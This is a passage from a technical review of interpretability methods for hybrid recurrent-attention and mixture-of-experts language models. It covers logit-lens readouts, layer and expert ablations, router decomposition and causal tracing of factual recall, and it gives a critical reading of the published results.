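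Each prompt lists eight entries such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", asks for the value of one key, and supplies the start of the answer, "The value of mango is". The next token should be "wood".

They in effect applied the logit lens to Qwen3.5-9B after each layer to find where the answer appears. They counted a readout as correct if the right value outscored the other seven. Accuracy stayed at chance up to layer 18, then jumped 67% of the way from chance to the full model's score at layer 19, a full-attention layer. Scores on general knowledge benchmarks rose more gradually. After 24 of the 32 layers, retrieval accuracy had reached 94% of its final level, while knowledge scores had reached only 47% of theirs.

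They then looked at the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before the jump, layers 16 to 18, which they call the Address block. They took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the final position from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases, and layer 19 shifted its attention to the entry for that question. Copying the output of other recurrent blocks never had this effect.

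Copying only the block's recurrent states just before the final token also worked in 99% of cases. The final token doesn't identify the key, which came a few tokens earlier. The recurrent state apparently carries "mango" forward, and the block reads it to write a vector that layer 19 uses to form its attention query.

Both prompts contain the same dictionary, so the copied vector could have carried the value "wood" instead of the key "mango". This seems unlikely, because the value wasn't readable before layer 19 and that layer's attention moved to the other entry. Zeng and colleagues also recomputed the attention with the block's effect removed from either the query or the keys. On a logarithmic scale, the correct entry's lead over the others fell from 5.45 to 1.36 when the effect was removed from the query, but only to 4.80 when it was removed from the keys. Repeating the swap with different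 values for the same keys would test more directly whether the vector carried the key or the value.

Removing the block from Qwen3.5-9B would have given the wrong impression of its role, because accuracy stayed at 100% even though the share of layer 19's attention on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%. Later attention layers recovered the answer. Smaller models are less able to recover it this way, and accuracy fell to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite 4.0 1B.

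The first recurrent block is also necessary. Switching off its mixing between positions reduced retrieval to 1%, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so the damage went far beyond retrieval. Replacing the whole block with a linear map applied to each token separately restored retrieval to 100%. The block therefore doesn't need to move information between tokens for this task.

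The Address block plays a similar enough role in the two model families that one family's block can work in the other. Zeng and colleagues put the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 4.0 1B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the models' coordinates. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% with no block and 24% with a linear map in its place. Moving Qwen3.5-9B's block into Granite 4.0 7B gave 94%. The reverse transfer reached only 46%, compared with 35% with no block.

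In larger models, several blocks perform this role together. Redirecting the answer in Qwen3.5-27B requires copying five blocks together, and the first attention layer they guide is layer 39. Mazaheri found that the passage's language reaches the answer position at the same layer in Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same layout. The tasks and model versions differ, so the match is only suggestive, but the recurrent layers just below 39 would be a good place to look for the signal that causes layer 39 to retrieve the language.

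These results suggest that "style memory" is too narrow a description of the recurrent state, which can also hold an exact word and use it to direct a lookup, at least over a few tokens. The results don't contradict split-prefill, where the question comes after the cut and the recurrent layers read the key again. Emptying the recurrent states after the question instead should make retrieval from the KV cache fail in the smaller models.

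### Removing layers one by one or in groups

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed single layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B and measured accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing attention layer 15 reduced accuracy most, followed by recurrent layer 0. Layer 15 is also the first attention layer that Zeng and colleagues' Address block guides in this model, and removing layer 0 alone reduces accuracy on their retrieval task to zero. The two studies thus point to the same two layers using different tasks, although Borobia and colleagues also removed each layer's feed-forward network.

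The results of removing whole groups of layers are harder to interpret. Removing the SSM heads from Falcon-H1-0.5B raised perplexity 53-fold, while removing attention raised it 3.2-fold. Qwen3.5 also showed a perplexity gap between removing its recurrent layers and removing its attention layers. But benchmark accuracy differed little depending on which kind of layer was removed. In Qwen, the average score was 20.2% after removing all 18 recurrent layers and 19.9% after removing 18 layers at random.

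Removing Qwen's six attention layers did more damage than removing six random layers, as long as the random set did not include layer 0. Perplexity was 625 without the attention layers and averaged 350 in the random trials that kept layer 0. The average across all random trials was 41,154, which makes attention look unusually dispensable, but only because the one trial that removed layer 0 reached 204,370.

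Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the logit lens could predict which removals would lower accuracy. They compared how much each removal changed the lens's output distribution with how much accuracy fell. The lens did not predict the losses, with correlations of −0.07 in Qwen and −0.005 in Falcon. In Falcon, removing the SSM heads changed the lens's output most in late layers, yet removing them from the whole last third of the network lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, only from 56.8% to 53.8%. The loss correlated somewhat better with how much each layer changed the size and direction of the stream, at 0.55 in Qwen and 0.27 in Falcon.

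A layer's position can also matter more than its type. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 models from scratch with 430 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Removing the first block reduced in-context retrieval by up to 90%. In hybrids that alternate Mamba and attention layers, removing whichever type came first in each block did the most harm. The attention layers in these models covered only about the last 2,000 tokens, so the models may rely on Mamba more than hybrids with full attention do.

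Lee and colleagues also found that Mamba and attention layers produce similar outputs in alternating hybrids but much less similar outputs in parallel hybrids, especially in early and middle layers. Decoding the two outputs separately should therefore reveal more in a parallel model such as Falcon-H1 than in an alternating one.

### When a fact from the prompt becomes readable

The logit lens can also show a fact from the prompt much later than layer 19. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) told Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B things such as "My dog's name is Pepper" and measured how this changed the hidden states during the user's next message. When the average change was decoded with the logit lens, "Pepper" ranked in the top ten only in about the last sixth of the layers. Halfway up the network, the typical rank was around 70,000.

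This is probably compatible with the jump at layer 19. Zeng and colleagues read only the position just before the answer and compared eight candidates, while Jumle averaged over a whole message and ranked the entire vocabulary. A lens user looking for a retrieved item should start at the position just before the answer and compare a few plausible answers.

Although the word was readable, the model used the fact properly in at most 15% of replies when Jumle added the stored change to a later conversation, compared with 96% to 98% when the statement was in the prompt. At higher strengths, the model mostly repeated "Pepper".

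Jumle also found that the model reads such a fact from the position where the prompt states it, and that the subject's position holds no copy. This is partly inevitable, since the model processes "dog" before "Pepper". When a fact is stored in the weights, the model can retrieve it at the subject's position, as the patching results in pure Mamba suggest.

### Facts stored in the weights

The dictionary experiments test in-context retrieval, not factual recall. Benchmarks often test both. MMLU tests knowledge, but the model has to answer with a letter, so it must also find the right option's letter in the prompt.

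Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, separated these demands in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. They stopped nine attention heads from collecting information at the final position. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%, but the average on six benchmarks that don't require picking a letter stayed at 70%. Michalak and Abreu found that Jamba loses about 42 points on MMLU without attention, but given this result, much of that loss may be a failure to match answers to letters.

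This result comes closer than any other published one to showing that a hybrid can use stored knowledge without the attention heads it needs for retrieval. It is still some way from explaining factual recall, because the six benchmarks test commonsense and school science more than facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and most of the model's attention heads stayed on.

There appears to be no published causal tracing of stored facts in Jamba, Zamba, Nemotron-H, Granite 4.0 or Qwen3.5, and no systematic lens study of them. Some lens readings and edits in Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron 3.5 involve stored facts, such as which country is shaped like a boot, but they don't establish where the model retrieved the fact. Coverage is better for language models that fill in blanks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced facts in four of these models and found that feed-forward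 networks carry most of the effect at the subject, while attention dominates at the answer.

Qwen3.5 has a feed-forward network in every layer, so one would expect it to retrieve facts about the subject in those networks too. It is harder to predict how the answer then reaches the end of the prompt. Attention layers could carry it, but so could the recurrent layers, since Mamba's SSM layers do this without attention.

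A state-swap experiment could help settle the question. One could run a hybrid on "Michael Jordan" and on "Pelé", combine the KV cache from the first run with the recurrent state from the second, and continue with "professionally played". A higher probability for "basketball" than for "soccer" would suggest that the sport came from the KV cache, and the reverse would suggest the recurrent state. Applying a lens to the residual stream after every layer would show whether the sport appears suddenly at an attention layer, as the dictionary values do, or builds up over many layers.

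## Lenses on mixture-of-experts layers

The logit lens works on the residual stream before and after a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer exactly as it does in a dense model, but no lens on the stream shows which experts the router selected. Transformers seem to retrieve many stored facts in their feed-forward networks, which an MoE layer splits into experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so it might be possible to find the one that supplies an answer such as "Paris" and read the word directly from its output, though reading a single expert takes more care than reading the stream.

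### The router and the experts

Write $a$ for the residual stream after a layer's attention or recurrent step, and $n=\text{norm}(a)$ for its normalised copy. The router multiplies $n$ by a matrix with one row for each of the layer's $N$ experts, which gives every expert a score:

$$s=W_r\,n$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call this set $T$. It turns their scores into weights $g_i$, runs only these experts, and adds the weighted outputs to the stream:

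$$h_{\ell+1}=a+\sum_{i\in T}g_i\,E_i(n)+\sum_jE^{\text{shared}}_j(n)$$

The last sum covers shared experts, which some designs run on every token whatever the router's scores.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. If the model applies a softmax to the two chosen scores, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Other models apply the softmax to all four scores and then drop the last two, which leaves weights of 0.64 and 0.24. The second method makes the layer's total output smaller when the router's scores are close together.

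An expert is usually a small gated network, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write as

$$E_i(n)=W^i_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W^i_{\text{gate}}n)\odot W^i_{\text{up}}n\big)$$

The entries of the vector inside the large brackets are the expert's neurons. Four models that come up below differ a good deal in how finely they divide the work:

| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Active per token | Shared experts |
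|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 45 | 128 | 8 | 1 |

### Three ways to read one expert

With the final normaliser's scale fixed, each word's score splits exactly into a part from the stream and a part from each expert. Whether the parts mean anything separately is Assumption 5. There is also a practical choice about which vector to decode. Take the invented two-word model again, with a stream of (3, 1) and an expert whose weighted output is (−0.2, 0.3):

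| Vector decoded | Value | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream alone | (3, 1) | 71% | 29% |
| Expert alone | (−0.2, 0.3) | 12% | 88% |
| Stream plus expert | (2.8, 1.3) | 67% | 33% |

As with a Mamba block's write, decoding the expert's output alone hides how small that output is, so the expert appears to push strongly towards Rome. Decoding the stream plus the expert's output gives Paris, but so does decoding the stream alone. The expert's actual effect is the difference between the first and third rows, a shift of about four percentage points towards Rome.

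Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, score the parts of an expert by this difference. If $p$ is the logit lens's probability for word $w$, and $v$ is one neuron's part of expert $i$'s output, the score is

$$\log p(w\mid a+g_iv)-\log p(w\mid a)$$

For the whole expert in the example, it gives about +0.14 for Rome and −0.06 for Paris. The scores of several experts don't add up to the score of the whole layer, because the normaliser and the softmax are both nonlinear, but each score does subtract what the stream contributed.

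### Is one expert enough?

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, did not make that subtraction. They took the highest-weighted of DeepSeekMoE's six active experts at each layer, added its output to the stream and applied the logit lens, which gave roughly the same next word as the full layer. The cosine similarity between the stream plus one expert and the stream plus all six was as high as 0.95 in some layers. They conclude that the top expert closely approximates the full set and that the others contribute little.

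The cosine can't support that conclusion without a baseline. Suppose the stream has norm 10 and six experts each write a vector of norm 1, all at right angles to the stream and to one another. No expert then matters more than any other. The cosines are:

| Compared vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Stream plus one expert, and stream plus all six | 0.976 |
| Stream with no expert, and stream plus all six | 0.971 |
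| One expert, and the sum of the six | 0.41 |

Nearly all of the similarity comes from the stream, which both vectors include. If each expert's output has norm 1.5 instead, the first two figures become 0.949 and 0.939, so even the highest reported values are compatible with six equally important experts. Chaudhari and colleagues report no figure for the stream alone. Comparing the expert outputs without the stream would have been more informative.

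Their formula also appears to add the stream twice, because they define the layer's output as the weighted experts plus the stream, and the lens equation then adds the stream to that output. This may be a notation error, since the text describes an expert plus the stream. If the code also added the stream twice, the first cosine in the example would rise from 0.976 to 0.994, and the no-expert figure would rise to 0.993.

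They also ran the model with one routed expert instead of six, and report that perplexity rose by only 5%. This is stronger evidence because it changes what the model computes. Even an expert output that barely changes the direction of the residual stream can affect which of two words the model predicts, and in this test the effect of removing it would reach the later layers and the output. Their plot shows normalised log perplexity, so the 5% may refer to the logarithm. In that case, a perplexity of 10 would rise to 11.2, an increase of 12%.

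The perplexity test has no baseline with zero routed experts either, and DeepSeekMoE's two shared experts presumably kept running. Li and colleagues did include such baselines, for other models. They asked for facts such as the capital of Canada and counted how often the right answer was among the model's top ten words:

| Model | Experts in use | Answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared and top four (normal) | 85% |
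| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared and top one | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared and second-ranked only | 4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared only | 3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Top one only | 0% |
| Mixtral | Top two (normal) | 90% |
| Mixtral | Top one | 86% |
| Mixtral | None | 0% |
| OLMoE | One | 15–19% |
| OLMoE | Three | 81% |

The top expert supplies most of what the routed experts add in Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, but not in OLMoE, so the claim that one expert is enough holds only for some models.

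Li and colleagues interpret the Qwen1.5-MoE rows as evidence of a division of labour, in which shared experts do general work such as recognising entities and routed experts refine the answer. The numbers are too coarse to show this, because removing the shared experts from every layer could disrupt the residual stream enough to impair the model generally. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the same ablation on ordinary text.

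### Giving experts labels

Herbst and colleagues use the logit lens to help describe what experts do. For each expert, they find the 20 text passages where the size of its weighted output, $g_i\lVert E_i(n)\rVert$, peaks highest. Ranking by the router's weight alone would be unreliable, because an expert can have a high weight and still output almost nothing. They decode the expert's output at those peaks and give the passages and the top three words to a language model, which writes a one-sentence label. They then give a second model 10 new passages where the expert was active and 10 where other experts in the layer were active, and it classifies each passage by whether it fits the label.

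They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. One in ERNIE responds to "and" in phrases like "boots and the like" and promotes "like" and "alike". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks more than in broad subjects such as biology.

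The F1 score tests whether the label predicts when an expert is active, but provides little evidence of what the expert writes. To test that, Herbst and colleagues built sentences with a trigger and a target, such as "the" and "room" in "the elephant in the room", and ranked the layer's experts by how much each raised the target's score. The labelled expert usually ranked first or at least in the top eight. OLMoE sends each token to eight experts, so a rank between four and eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Selection is still informative, because the router left the expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. Herbst and colleagues describe the test as causal, but it is a lens reading with a fixed normaliser scale and doesn't involve switching any expert off.

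The lens makes this method less reliable in early layers. An expert in OLMoE's second layer is active on "amine" in "glutamine", which fits its label about chemical suffixes, but its decoded words are fragments such as "endar" and "uba". Herbst and colleagues say that early projections are noisy, and in those layers they rely on which tokens the router sends to each expert. They also find that the words experts promote become much more specialised in late layers. Some of that increase may come from the lens, because an early expert that writes something precise in coordinates unlike those of $W_U$ would look unspecialised.

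An ordinary expert's output also varies with its input, so it has no fixed list of words. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, avoid this by building small models whose experts have a single neuron each:

$$E_i(n)=w^{\text{up}}_i\,\text{SiLU}(w^{\text{down}}_i\cdot n)$$

Here $w^{\text{up}}_i$ is a vector and the rest of the expression is a single number, so the expert can only write more or less of the same direction. Projecting $w^{\text{up}}_i$ onto the vocabulary therefore describes the expert for every input. Judged by their top ten words, about 15% of all 8,192 experts in one model were clear specialists, such as one with "London, Paris, Berlin, Rome". Another 65% mixed several meanings, a high share for experts this simple.

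They then tested the labels by intervening on the experts. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23% on relevant prompts, and rewriting its output vector lowered it by 46%, whereas blocking a random expert had no effect. Labels of this kind describe what an expert would write if the router chose it. The router seldom chose the experts labelled for numbers and for discourse words such as "Moreover" on the test prompts, so blocking them also had no effect.

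The same study has the clearest example of a lens inside an MoE layer. In one version of the model, each layer applies its experts in three rounds and chooses new ones after each round. The logit lens shows the correct next word becoming more probable at every round in every layer, with a total gain of 4.3% in the last layer. However, the updates from different rounds mostly point in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.805, so the steady rise isn't a chain of distinct steps. Ternovtsii and Bilak ran this test on a 36-million-parameter model, which they deliberately undertrained so that the changes would be visible. Its perplexity was 300 or more, compared with about 34 for their converged models.

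Ordinary experts can be broken into single-neuron pieces too. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the contribution of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ as

$$c^e_i=g_e\,a^e_i\,w^e_i$$

where $a^e_i$ is the neuron's activation and $w^e_i$ is its column of $W^e_{\text{down}}$. The column is fixed, so a lens could decode it once, as with the one-neuron experts. The activation can be negative, in which case the neuron lowers the words it would otherwise raise.

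Zhou and colleagues measured the size of these contributions, without decoding them, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code in six MoE models. For each kind of text, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance. The agreement isn't only due to both samples using the same experts, because the overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points lower when the researchers kept the number of neurons from each expert fixed but drew those neurons at random.

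Most experts contained top neurons for several kinds of text. This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' labels, since an expert that closes brackets would be useful in both mathematics and code. A single list of decoded words for a whole expert can therefore blend the contributions of neurons that matter in quite different texts.

### What the router reads

A lens measures the stream along the rows of $W_U$, and the router measures it along the rows of $W_r$. These directions need not match. Suppose the invented model's stream has a third number that $W_U$ ignores, and the router chooses expert A when it is positive and expert B when it is negative. The streams (2, 0.5, 1) and (2, 0.5, −1) then give identical lens readouts, with Paris ahead. If A writes (1, 0, 0) and B writes (0, 3, 0), the first stream still gives Paris after the layer, but the second gives Rome, a change that a lens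 user could not have predicted from the readout before the layer.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split real hidden states along these lines. They use a singular value decomposition of the router matrix to find the directions it can read, and divide the state into two perpendicular parts:

$$h=h^{\text{control}}+h^{\text{content}},\qquad W_r\,h^{\text{content}}=0$$

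The control part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. In gpt-oss-20b, that limit is 32 of 2,880 dimensions. It follows from the algebra that the content part can't change the router's scores directly. If the router receives a normalised copy of the stream, the content part has a small indirect effect because it changes the number that the normaliser divides by. This changes how evenly the weights are spread, but without router biases it can't change which experts score highest.

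Across six MoE models, classifiers trained on the control part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as expected. They predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time, while classifiers trained on the content part predicted it 65% to 75% of the time. Ye and colleagues infer that experts turn the current layer's content into the next layer's control signal. They describe the 35% as almost no information, but this understates it, since random guessing among 32 to 128 experts would be right 1% to 3% of the time.

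The content part also predicted the current expert about 67% of the time, even though the router can't read it.

Token identity, language and position were mainly in the content part, especially in the middle layers. A logit lens on the content part would therefore probably give much the same words as a lens on the whole stream, while a lens on the control part would probably give less recognisable output. Nobody appears to have tried either. Both would be easy to try, because each word's score splits exactly between the two parts once the normaliser's scale is fixed.

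To see what the control signal tracks, Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by the sequence of top experts they passed through in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

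They also clustered the parts of the hidden state directly. Samples of ten tokens contained 4.3 different tokens on average in control clusters and 1.1 in content clusters. An automated rater found at least 95% of clusters interpretable whichever part they came from, so the evidence for a difference between the parts is the variety of tokens.

Routing also depends on the information that attention has moved to the position. When Li and colleagues switched off one attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE, the average weight of the top four experts fell by 54% and the study's measure of factual accuracy fell by 29%. Forcing a particular expert on in the next layer brought accuracy back to 85% of its original level. If the head was still off during this test, the expert recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

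*Beyond the Trace* (2026) estimates a lens readout from the model's routing. It reduces the readout to 64 axes and fits a linear map that predicts them from statistics on which experts the model used, with 99 statistics for gpt-oss-20b and 387 for two models with 128 experts per layer. The model produces these statistics as it generates text, so the estimate avoids a second pass through the network, although fitting the map still requires the lens. Some of the axes represent reasoning concepts, but others mark the kind of text, such as digits or non-English words, and estimating those accurately would provide little information about reasoning.

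### A Jacobian averaged over routes

The J-lens needs the derivative of everything above the layer it reads, which now includes routers. Leaving out shared experts, the derivative of one MoE layer is

$$\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial a}=I+\sum_{i\in T}\left(g_i\,\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial a}+E_i\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial a}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the change in each chosen expert's output, and the second is the change in its weight. There is no term for a change in $T$ because a small enough nudge almost never alters which experts the router picks. Where it does, the output jumps and has no derivative.

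The average Jacobian can miss the router's effect entirely. Suppose a layer uses one expert at a time with weight 1, and the router sends positive values of some number $h$ to an expert that writes +1 and negative values to an expert that writes −1. The sign of $h$ determines the output, but the derivative is 0 everywhere except at $h = 0$, where the output jumps, so the average Jacobian is 0. For a standard normal $h$, the best straight-line fit has a slope of about 0.80. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* connects the average Jacobian to that fit with a theorem that does not cover functions with jumps, even when the hidden states are Gaussian.

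The jumps are usually smaller in models with many active experts. If eight experts are active and the ninth-ranked expert overtakes the eighth, only the expert with the smallest weight is replaced. Mixtral has two active experts, so its jumps should be larger.

The J-lens also averages over tokens that the router sends to different experts. Suppose one expert in a layer handles one token in 16 and turns some direction into a score for "Paris" with a slope of 1, while the other experts ignore that direction. The average slope is then 1/16. If the router sends every token about France to that expert, the J-lens understates the expert's effect on those tokens sixteenfold. If other experts turn the same direction into scores for other words, the readout mixes those words in. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) compared the average Jacobians of different experts in a trained MoE model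 and found little overlap between the directions they respond to most strongly, so the mixing could be substantial.

One remedy would be to fit a separate average for each expert, using only the tokens that the router sent there. This would need more text than the original recipe's 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which would give each expert in a layer like Qwen3-30B-A3B's about 8,000 tokens on average, and rarely used experts far fewer. Fitting a separate average for every combination of eight experts is infeasible because there are more than a trillion combinations.

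Several J-lenses for MoE models are public, including those for Inkling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the larger Qwen hybrids. Hugging Face's *jspace lenses* include one for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, fitted on 100 Wikipedia passages. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online viewer for these readouts, covers the gpt-oss family. All of these lenses use the same matrix for every route in a layer.

How well these lenses work on mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers is mostly unmeasured. Nemotron 3.5's J-lens rarely beat the logit lens in Wang and Reid's tests, but that model also has recurrent layers, so its experts may not be the cause. No tuned lens for an MoE language model appears to have been published, and Chaudhari and colleagues leave it to future work. A tuned lens would also average over routes, though it would be fitted to activations that include the effects of the jumps.

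### Which experts recall a fact

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, applied activation patching to single experts. For each fact they compared the score of the right answer with that of a wrong one, for example Virginia and Milan as the location of Virginia State Route 33. Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings shrinks the right answer's lead. They then restored an MoE layer's output at the last position from the clean run and measured how much of the lead returned. After choosing a layer and an expert on 128 facts, they tested them on 128 others:

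| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 | 19 |
| Lead restored by the whole layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Lead restored by the chosen expert | 0.46 (expert 69) | 0.10 (expert 6) |
| Chosen expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, one expert out of 128 accounts for 51% of the layer's effect. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than its partner, but the pair of experts that the router picked restored 0.30 more than random pairs did. So a successful patch of a whole MoE layer doesn't imply that any one expert is responsible.

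The length of the vector an expert writes matters here, as it did for the cosines. Lu and colleagues found that expert 69 had an advantage of 0.46 over an active expert with a similar router weight. The advantage fell to 0.19 when they scaled the two patches to equal length. Expert 69's direction is still better than the other expert's, but more than half of its advantage came from writing a longer vector.

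Expert 69 could be strengthening an answer already present in the stream, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that it stores the facts. To qualify, an expert had to be active on at least half of the first 128 facts, which ruled out experts that specialize in a few facts. But a patch taken from a different fact restored nothing (−0.03), so the expert's output does depend on the fact. Layer 44 is also close to the model's output, so the answer should already have reached the last position by then.

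The logit lens could test, with little compute, whether expert 69 amplifies the right answer or supplies it. Most of the restored lead, 0.39 out of 0.46, came from a higher score for the right answer, and only a few layers remain above layer 44 to produce it indirectly. The expert is amplifying the answer if the lens already ranks it highly just before layer 44 and the expert's output raises it further, and supplying it if the answer isn't there beforehand. Herbst and colleagues give a label for another expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they labelled every expert in the layers they studied, so a description of expert 69 should already exist, possibly for a different version of the model.

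Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for experts tied to single facts. They asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and kept the questions that the model answered correctly in only some of them. For each one they looked for experts that received more weight in the languages where the answer was right, after excluding experts that were prominent on many questions. They then switched those experts off, about 20 per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and counted how many correct answers became wrong:

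| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The control in the second row makes this good evidence that the experts matter for particular questions. These experts were spread fairly evenly over the layers, and most were unique to one question. However, the method applies only to facts that a model knows unreliably, and the effect was clearly weaker for questions the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages.

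This scattered pattern is consistent with the single prominent expert in layer 44, expert 69. Bandarkar and colleagues left out the last six layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which include layer 44, and their filter against generally useful experts would probably have removed expert 69 anyway.

The two studies also remove experts in different ways. Lu and colleagues kept the router's choice fixed, which isolates one expert's contribution. Bandarkar and colleagues lowered the expert's router score to the minimum so that another expert took its place, which is closer to testing whether the model can do without it. Some answers may have stayed correct because the replacement was good enough. In 3% to 4% of cases, the replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one.

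Li and colleagues found similar redundancy. In Qwen1.5-MoE, switching off the five experts most important for capital cities lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer (1 if it always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) only from 0.71 to 0.68. Switching off ten lowered it to 0.40. In OLMoE, switching off ten lowered it from 1.0 to 0.76, which is a drop of 24%, not the 76% given in their abstract.

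None of these studies patched single experts at the subject's last token, where dense transformers and Mamba both seem to retrieve facts. An experiment there could also separate the effect of the router's choice from that of the experts' input. One could run a model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and "Pelé professionally played", then force the second run to use the first run's experts at the subject without patching the residual stream. If "basketball" became more likely, the choice of experts would itself carry part of the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues tried something similar when they raised the router scores of a question's experts in every language. This didn't help the model answer, which suggests that the right experts help little without the right input.
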